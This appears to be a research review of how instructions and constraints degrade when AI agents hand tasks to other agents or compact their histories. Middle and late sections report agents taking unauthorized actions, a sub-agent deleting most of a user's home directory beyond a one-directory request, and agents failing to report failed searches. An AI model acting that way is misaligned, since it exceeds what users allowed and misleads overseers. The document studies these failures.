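Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Decomposition Tax*, measured how much language models benefit from access to the original problem when they solve mathematics problems in stages. In the main experiment, the first of four stages listed the problem's quantities and the question, and the later stages turned these into a calculation and an answer. Bu and colleagues ran each chain twice with the same prompts, once giving each stage after the first only the previous stage's output, and once also giving it the original problem.

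Access to the source helped Google's gemma-3-12B most. It solved 15.0% of a set of difficult problems without the source and 55.5% with it, a gain of 40.5 percentage points. In their main experiment, Bu and colleagues tested 20 models on these problems, and 17 showed a clear gain. The newer gemma-4-12B still gained 37 points. All the models were fairly small, with at most 24 billion parameters, so the largest commercial models might lose less accuracy without the source.

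A list of quantities can be accurate but omit the relationships needed to solve a problem. Suppose a train ticket and a bus ticket cost £12 together, and the train ticket costs £4 more. A list containing "£12", "£4" and "find the price of the bus ticket" doesn't show that £12 is the total or which ticket costs more. When Bu and colleagues told the first stage to also list "every relationship stated between" the quantities, the benefit of seeing the original problem fell from 36.5 points to 7.0 for gemma-3-12B in a three-stage version of the chain.

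Showing a model the original also makes its prompt longer, and the extra length alone might have helped. To test this, Bu and colleagues gave three models a placebo, a copy of the problem with at most one word left visible and the rest blanked out. The placebo added at least 60% as much text as the real problem did, but accuracy didn't improve. Showing half of the words recovered almost no accuracy either. A mathematics problem, unlike a width, may be useless if one crucial phrase is missing, so partial access to the source can help much less than the formula above suggests.

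Bu and colleagues then built chains in which only one handoff lost much information, and showed the original to just one stage. All seven models did better when the stage after the lossy handoff saw the original than when the stage before it did. For gemma-3-12B, showing the original to the stage after the loss recovered 23.5 points of accuracy, almost as much as the 25.0 from showing it to every stage. Showing it to the stage before the loss lowered accuracy by 2.5 points.

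Giving the original problem to the stage before the loss didn't help because that stage already had a fairly complete restatement, and anything the original added still had to pass through the lossy handoff. This doesn't explain why the early repair made all seven models slightly worse on the difficult problems. On the easier ones, it made only three of them slightly worse. Similarly, a director with time to speak to only one person might do better to brief the team working from a vague summary than the manager who wrote it.

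It is hard to know in advance which stage needs the original most. Bu and colleagues proposed a rule for predicting this from the stages' instructions, but it failed when they tested it on new chains. Giving every stage the original avoids this problem, and it typically increased the text the models processed by only 17%. The increase would be larger if the original were a long contract rather than a short problem.

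Avoiding a chain worked best for these problems. Gemma-3-12B solved 79.5% of the difficult problems when it worked through each one in a single call, compared with 55.5% in four stages with source access. The benefit of source access may be smaller outside mathematics. Bu and colleagues could cleanly score only one other task, which they tested with two models, and the gains were smaller in all four comparisons.

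### Writing each note from the full record

Sometimes the agents have no complete original to reread, because they are still working out what the message should contain. Liu studied this with 56 small text-based worlds with hidden rules. One world had two dials, two buttons and four lamps. The agent had to discover, among other things, that two of the lamps showed how to set the dials.

Each life in a world was scored from 0 to 5 and ended when the agent reached the goal, ran out of moves or broke a fatal rule. Each new life had a different layout but the same rules. The designer could state the rules of any world in 300 characters, and agents that received the designer's note nearly always did well. Any agent that left the rules out of its own note therefore had enough space to include them.

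Liu compared one agent that played eight lives and remembered everything with a chain of eight agents that played one life each. Each agent in the chain inherited a 300-character note and wrote a new one from that note and its own life. All six models did worse in the chain. GPT-6.1 Sol, for example, averaged 3.77 over the last four lives in the chain and 4.41 as a single agent. For four of the models, the eighth agent in the chain did about as well as a single agent on its fourth life.

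The chain differed from the single agent in three ways: a new agent took over after every life, each agent had to compress its knowledge into 300 characters, and each agent wrote its note from an earlier note. Two other kinds of chain separated these effects. The table gives GPT-6.1 Sol's scores in the ten worlds where its loss was largest.

| Who plays | What the player receives | What the writer of the note sees | Average score, last four lives |
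| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One agent | Its whole history | No note | 4.24 |
| A new agent each life | The record of all earlier lives | No note | 4.29 |
| A new agent each life | A 300-character note | The record of all lives so far | 3.47 |
| A new agent each life | A 300-character note | The previous note and one life | 1.65 |

Changing the agent made almost no difference. Compressing the full record into a note lowered scores by 0.82 points, and writing each note from the previous one lowered them by another 1.82. Giving the writer the full record therefore recovered 70% of the loss. It recovered 82% for GPT-6 Astra but only 40% for the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra, partly because Terra was worse at summarizing a full record.

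These percentages are probably too high, because Liu chose the worlds where the loss was largest. An unlucky run in the ordinary chain would lower a world's score and make Liu more likely to choose it. Across all 56 worlds, access to the record recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 points that GPT-6.1 Sol lost, or about 61%, so repeated compression still seems to have caused most of its loss.

The notes were good at preserving what agents had already worked out. When one of GPT-6.1 Sol's notes stated a fact correctly, the next note did too 89% of the time, but when a fact was missing, the next note supplied it only 14% of the time. For example, one agent might see a lamp blink with a dial in one position, and a later agent might see it glow dimly with the dial in another. Neither observation means much alone, so neither agent writes it down, and later agents can't compare the two. In worlds that a single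 agent could solve within two lives, the chain lost almost nothing.

This kind of loss matters more for unfinished work than for clear instructions. An agent can pass on "do not delete anything until I confirm" without working anything out first, and in Zeng's experiment, strong models that rewrote only the latest version of a brief preserved nearly all of its facts. But when an agent is halfway through tracking down a software fault, it may not yet be clear which of its observations matter.

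Tessler and colleagues' human players kept up with individual players without a full record, but this doesn't show that people are better at handovers. The players had two lives each instead of one and could write longer messages. They also played the same levels as the previous player, so they could pass on a route that had worked, whereas a route was useless to Liu's agents.

### Better prompts and longer notes

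Rereading the full record takes time and money, so Liu tested whether a better prompt would work just as well. The test used three prompts with GPT-6.1 Sol, in the ten worlds where the model's loss was largest.

| Instruction to the writer | Limit in characters | Score | Score with the ordinary request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revise the inherited note instead of writing a new one | 300 | 1.98 | 1.65 |
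| List what is confirmed, ruled out and still open | 300 | 1.57 | 1.65 |
| List what is confirmed, ruled out and still open | 600 | 1.95 | 2.48 |
| Mark which rules are verified and record unexplained observations | 1,500 | 3.49 | 3.83 |

None of the prompts came close to the 3.47 that a 300-character note achieved when its writer had the full record, except where the note could be five times as long. Even at that length, the ordinary request did better. A prompt can't make an agent report evidence that an earlier agent left out. The small gain from revising the inherited note might be chance, since there were only ten worlds.

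With the ordinary request, longer notes raised the score from 1.65 at 300 characters to 3.83 at 1,500, probably because agents had room to include observations they didn't yet understand. The score was no higher at 3,000 characters. A longer note is therefore a reasonable substitute when nobody has kept the record, although every later agent has to read the extra text.

Liu points out that a record kept outside the agent's working context uses storage rather than context. But the model that writes each note still has to read the record. Over eight lives of equal length, the writers would read 36 lives' worth of records, compared with eight if each read only the record of its own life. For an agent with a history of hundreds of thousands of words, rereading everything at each handoff could be slow and expensive, and eventually the history won't fit in the model's context. If the main worry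 is losing a user's constraints, storing them in a separate list, as in the compaction experiments, is much cheaper.

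## Whether AI delegation chains behave like serial reproduction

An AI agent that restates a task for another agent is much like one of Bartlett's students retelling a story. But in the theory of why chains drift, and in many of the experiments behind it, each link sees only the latest version, every link does the same job, the message is never split up, the links share a prior, and nothing outside the chain corrects mistakes. Repeated compaction fits these assumptions fairly well, and better than delegation to sub-agents does, because the same model often writes every summary.

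| Assumption | An agent compacting its own history | A coordinator briefing sub-agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each link sees only the latest version | In some software | Usually, apart from shared files |
| Every link does the same job | Yes | No |
| The message stays whole | Yes | No, the coordinator splits it |
| Links share a prior | Yes, if one model writes every summary | Often |
| Nothing outside the chain corrects mistakes | No, agents can check files and tests | No, for the same reason |

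### How well agent systems fit

Some coding agents keep the user's words after compaction. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven such agents, found that Mistral Vibe puts the user's earlier messages back alongside the summary. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Codex CLI restores its initial context, though this may not include everything the user has said since. In OpenCode, which Salle and colleagues used for their tests, by contrast, even the user's first message disappears unless the summary restates it.

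Sub-agents usually receive very little of the original request. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) tested search systems in which a coordinating model wrote a question for each sub-agent. The sub-agent received only that question, and the coordinator received only the sub-agent's final answer.

Coordinators also split a job into parts, so a constraint on the whole job has to reach every worker that might break it. Suppose a constraint has a 95% chance of surviving each handoff. In a line of three handoffs, it reaches the end 86% of the time. If a coordinator instead briefs two supervisors, each of them briefs two more, and each of those briefs two workers, there are 14 handoffs, and all eight workers receive the constraint only 49% of the time. The deepest hierarchies that Xu and colleagues tested had this shape, so splitting the work may explain part of their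 high rate of unauthorized actions.

Delegation can also fail in ways that have no counterpart in serial reproduction. In *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026), a benchmark of office work, agents sometimes didn't delegate when they needed to, gave too little information, or delegated at the wrong time. One agent asked another to test code before creating the branch (a separate line of work on the code) that the tester needed.

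A short brief can still help the next agent by leaving out clutter. In *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared agents that shared one full history with agents that passed each other short messages. The short messages helped consistently when they contained nearly everything the next agent needed, especially with weaker models. Stronger models gained less from the shorter text and lost more when a message left something out.

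The assumption of a shared prior probably fits AI agents better than people, since copies of one model should have more similar expectations than a group of students. But some systems mix models. When Xu and colleagues gave a strong coordinator weaker workers, the team took unauthorized actions in 12.5% of tasks, compared with 0.6% when every agent was strong. The weaker models may just have been worse at following limits, so the result doesn't show that their priors caused the increase.

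Agents can also get information from outside the chain by running tests, opening files or searching the web. These checks mostly help preserve the goal, since a failed test rarely reveals a forgotten constraint. A saved record may not help either if nothing prompts the agent to open it. Salle and colleagues saved the full history to a file before each compaction and told the agent where to find it, but this didn't improve its scores.

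Reviewers have a similar problem if they can read only what the chain has produced. Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, tested this with eight problems about assigning staff and resources. A planner working from short reports got five right, and the total was still five after a reviewer checked the plans against the same reports. When the reviewer could also open the full records, all eight were right.

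Xu and colleagues had more success when their software compared each action with the user's original request, rather than with information passed down the chain, before allowing it. This reduced unauthorized actions in all six model configurations and lowered task completion by only 1.6 percentage points. When they passed a list of permissions down the chain instead, the checks blocked up to 54.5% of the actions the tasks required.

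### When the job is to copy

The strongest evidence that drift isn't inevitable comes from Zeng, where the strong model kept at least 97.3% of twelve invented facts through six handoffs in all five formats. The facts included names, numbers and limits, such as a ban on undoing a database change. The model kept all the facts when it wrote ordinary prose and was instructed to convey every fact and copy names and numbers exactly.

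This doesn't contradict the theory, because a strong model instructed to copy a message in its context has very little uncertainty about the message, so its prior has little influence on the copy.

Zeng had the strong model work out, at each link, which part of the brief was most urgent before passing it on. The messages became 24% to 53% longer, but any effect on accuracy was at most 1.8 points. The extra task was light, though, and the model still had to pass on everything.

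A much smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, kept only 61% to 82% of the facts, depending on the format. When the format was JSON with six fixed headings, the model lost 20% of the facts when it first put the brief under the headings, but less than five percentage points more over the next five handoffs. With free prose, it lost nearly 22 points over the same five handoffs. Fixed headings therefore seem to protect information once it is under them, but a weak model can lose a lot while putting it there.

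Zeng also changed one person's name after the small model's third handoff. The wrong name survived three more handoffs in 83% to 100% of chains, depending on the format, about as often as the right name did in unaltered copies of the same chains (86% to 100%). A chain that copies facts well also copies mistakes well, and a reader could not have worked out which name was right from anything else in these messages.

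However, names are a poor test of drift toward a prior, because one invented name is about as plausible as another. The same is true of many of Zeng's other facts. A better test would include instructions that conflict with the model's prior.

### When each link changes something

Ao and colleagues report a much worse result. Accuracy on 200 multiple-choice questions fell from 90.7% with a single model to 22.5% with a five-stage chain, which is no better than guessing among four options. Most of the drop occurred at the first handoff. Two-stage chains got 41.2% right, and three-stage chains got 43.5%.

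The set-up explains much of this collapse. The later stages never saw the question, and the first stage had instructions not to answer it, although an answer would have been the most useful message to pass on. The last stage had to choose an answer to a question it could only reconstruct from other models' notes. These results show how badly a chain can perform under such restrictions, but they are a poor guide to how fast an ordinary brief deteriorates.

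Ao and colleagues also prove that no network of agents can beat an ideal decision-maker who sees all the same information, unless the network brings in new information. A real chain might come close to this limit or fall far below it.

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) studies more realistic work. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, contains documents from 52 fields, including accounts, recipes and sheet music. A model makes a change, such as splitting a ledger into a separate file for each type of expense. In a new session, the model reverses the change, in this case by merging the files. If it makes no mistakes, it ends up with the original document.

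After ten of these pairs of edits, or 20 interactions, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had lost an average of 25% of the content. These were among the best models in the spring of 2026, and newer ones may do considerably better. GPT-5.4 scored 71.5% at the end, compared with 14.7% for a version of GPT-4o from 16 months earlier.

About 80% of the total loss occurred in pairs of edits that each lowered a document's score by at least ten points, and only 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs contained such a drop. The documents seem to have degraded mainly through occasional large errors, whereas the stories in Bartlett's chains changed through many small adjustments that made them more conventional.

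The losses also continued for longer than in Ghafouri and Ferrara's library chains. In an extended test, GPT-5.4's score fell from 72.9% after 20 interactions to 58.7% after 100. The decline slowed but didn't stop. Python code was an exception, since 17 of the 19 models could edit it with almost no loss.

Laban and colleagues gave a fresh instruction for every edit, so their experiment measures damage to the work rather than to the instruction. In a delegation chain, an agent might receive a distorted brief and then make a separate mistake while carrying it out.

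### Drift within one conversation

In a single conversation, the original instruction usually stays visible, as in a chain with source access. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, gave models a writing task with fixed rules, such as using exactly three bullet points and a formal tone. Over eight turns, they kept asking for changes that conflicted with the rules, such as adding a personal anecdote. At each turn, they measured how much each model's next-word probabilities differed from GPT-4.1's.

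The gap between the models' behavior and GPT-4.1's fluctuated around a steady, nonzero level instead of growing. Simulated customer-service conversations gave similar results.

Dongre and colleagues suggest that a restoring force pulls a model back when it strays, because a large gap at one turn usually became smaller at the next. But this would also happen if each turn's gap were a random number unrelated to the one before, since the number after an unusually large one will probably be smaller. Plotting the change in the gap against its current size would give a slope of about −1 for unrelated numbers, and the actual slope was −0.96 for GPT-4.1 and −1.05 for Llama 3.1 70B. The simplest explanation is that very little carried over from one turn to the next, which would still mean that drift wasn't building up.

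Repeating the goal usually brought the models closer to GPT-4.1, although one estimate of Llama 3.1 70B's long-run gap rose slightly, from 14.8 to 15.7. These results don't show what happens after compaction removes the original rules from the context.

### An instruction restated three times

Together, the human and AI experiments suggest that when each model in a delegation chain has to interpret or shorten the instructions, the ordinary goal will probably persist, while unusual limits and exceptions will shift toward what the model considers normal for the task.

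Here is an invented example. A manager writes: "Move our customer records to the new database by Friday. Leave out accounts that closed before 2020. Keep the old database running until Priya has checked the totals, and don't email any customers." Three agents then restate it in turn:

1. "Move the customer records to the new database by Friday, leaving out accounts that closed before 2020. Have Priya check the totals before shutting down the old database. No customer emails."
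2. "Move the customer records to the new database by Friday, leaving out old closed accounts. Check the totals, then shut down the old database."
3. "Move all active customer records to the new database by Friday, verify the totals and retire the old database."

The goal and the deadline survive all three restatements. The ban on emails disappears, as it could in any chain that loses details. The other changes make the job look more like a standard database move. The manager never asked anyone to shut down the old database, but the first agent assumes this is the next step. The second agent no longer mentions Priya, so any agent can now do the check. The third turns "old closed accounts" into a rule that only active customers count, which excludes someone who closed an account last year.

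Each version still reads as a sensible plan, and the final one still mentions the records, both databases, Friday and the totals.

A real incident in July 2026 had a similar outcome. According to Xu and colleagues, a user asked OpenAI's Codex to clean up one project directory, and a sub-agent deleted most of the user's home directory. The limit to one directory may not have been lost in a handoff, since OpenAI traced the problem to an agent with full access to the file system, which the user's request hadn't authorized.

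Stojanovska and colleagues provide more direct evidence that models add their own assumptions when they restate a task. Their coordinators often added details to the questions they wrote for sub-agents, and many were wrong when the subject was more recent than the model's training data. One coordinator needed the release year of a book called *The Calamity Club*, but told its sub-agent to look for "the most notable film or short film" with that title. The coordinator may have changed the task toward something more familiar, since people more often speak of a film's release year than a book's. Or it may have filled a gap in the prompt, which seems to have listed the titles without saying that they were books.

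Another coordinator rejected a correction from outside the chain. Its sub-agent reported that *A Gathering of Shadows* came out in 2016, but the coordinator dated the book to 2022 and treated the report as an error.

Delegation hurt accuracy more when the models' own knowledge was out of date. For older facts, a single agent and a coordinator that had to delegate both averaged 77% accuracy. For facts from after the models' training, the single agent got 75% and the coordinator 66%. Wrong assumptions can explain some of this gap, but the agents also used their search tools badly and didn't report when a search had failed.

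### Why the losses don't simply multiply

Salle and colleagues' figures give a rough sense of how quickly goals and limits might separate. A single compaction kept 93.8% of feature requirements and 63.2% of scope exclusions. If these rates held independently for three handoffs, the shares left would be

0.938³ ≈ 83% of feature requirements

0.632³ ≈ 25% of scope exclusions

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the same kind of calculation to turn a 3% loss of intent at each handoff into a 14.1% loss over five agents. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the losses are independent, which is unlikely in practice.

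Some limits are probably easier to keep than others. Suppose that every summary keeps the same 60% of the exclusions, and that each of the others has an 8% chance of surviving each summary. The first summary would still keep 63.2% on average, but three summaries would keep 60% instead of 25%. If each exclusion has its own fixed chance of survival, the average after three handoffs must be between 25% and 63%. The rules that Salle and colleagues tracked on ProgramBench also disappeared more slowly than simple multiplication predicts.

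A requirement could also become less likely to survive each handoff as the chain goes on. Once an agent has shortened "until Priya has checked the totals" to "check the totals", the next agent has less reason to treat the check as important. Sun and colleagues found similarly weakened requirements in handoff notes.

Losses may also come in clusters, because one careless restatement can remove several limits at once. Clustering wouldn't change the average number of limits that survive, but it would make a message more likely to arrive either intact or badly damaged. The 63.2% figure comes from agents summarizing long working sessions, so it may greatly overstate the losses for an agent that only has to restate a four-line brief.

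### Testing for a prior over tasks

Few studies seem to have measured what a model expects a task to involve and then checked whether restated instructions shift toward those expectations. Without a separate measure of the prior, any explanation of how the instructions change has the same weakness as Bartlett's.

An experimenter could first ask a model to write many briefs for "move customer records to a new database", with no other information. Suppose 70% of these briefs include an instruction to shut down the old database. The experimenter could then start some chains with that instruction and others with an instruction to keep the old database running, and have each model in a chain restate the task for the next.

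If the prior causes the changes, the shutdown should eventually appear about equally often in both sets of chains. That share might not be 70%, because a model that always picks the most likely plan could include the shutdown nearly every time. If the links only delete details, the instruction to keep the database running might disappear, but no instruction to shut it down should replace it. The links would also need some freedom in how they restate the task, because a strong model that copies everything would reveal very little about its prior.

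A second comparison could use limits of the same length, some that models usually include in such a brief and some that they don't. If the usual ones remain through more links, the experimenter could delete one halfway along the chain and see whether it reappears later.
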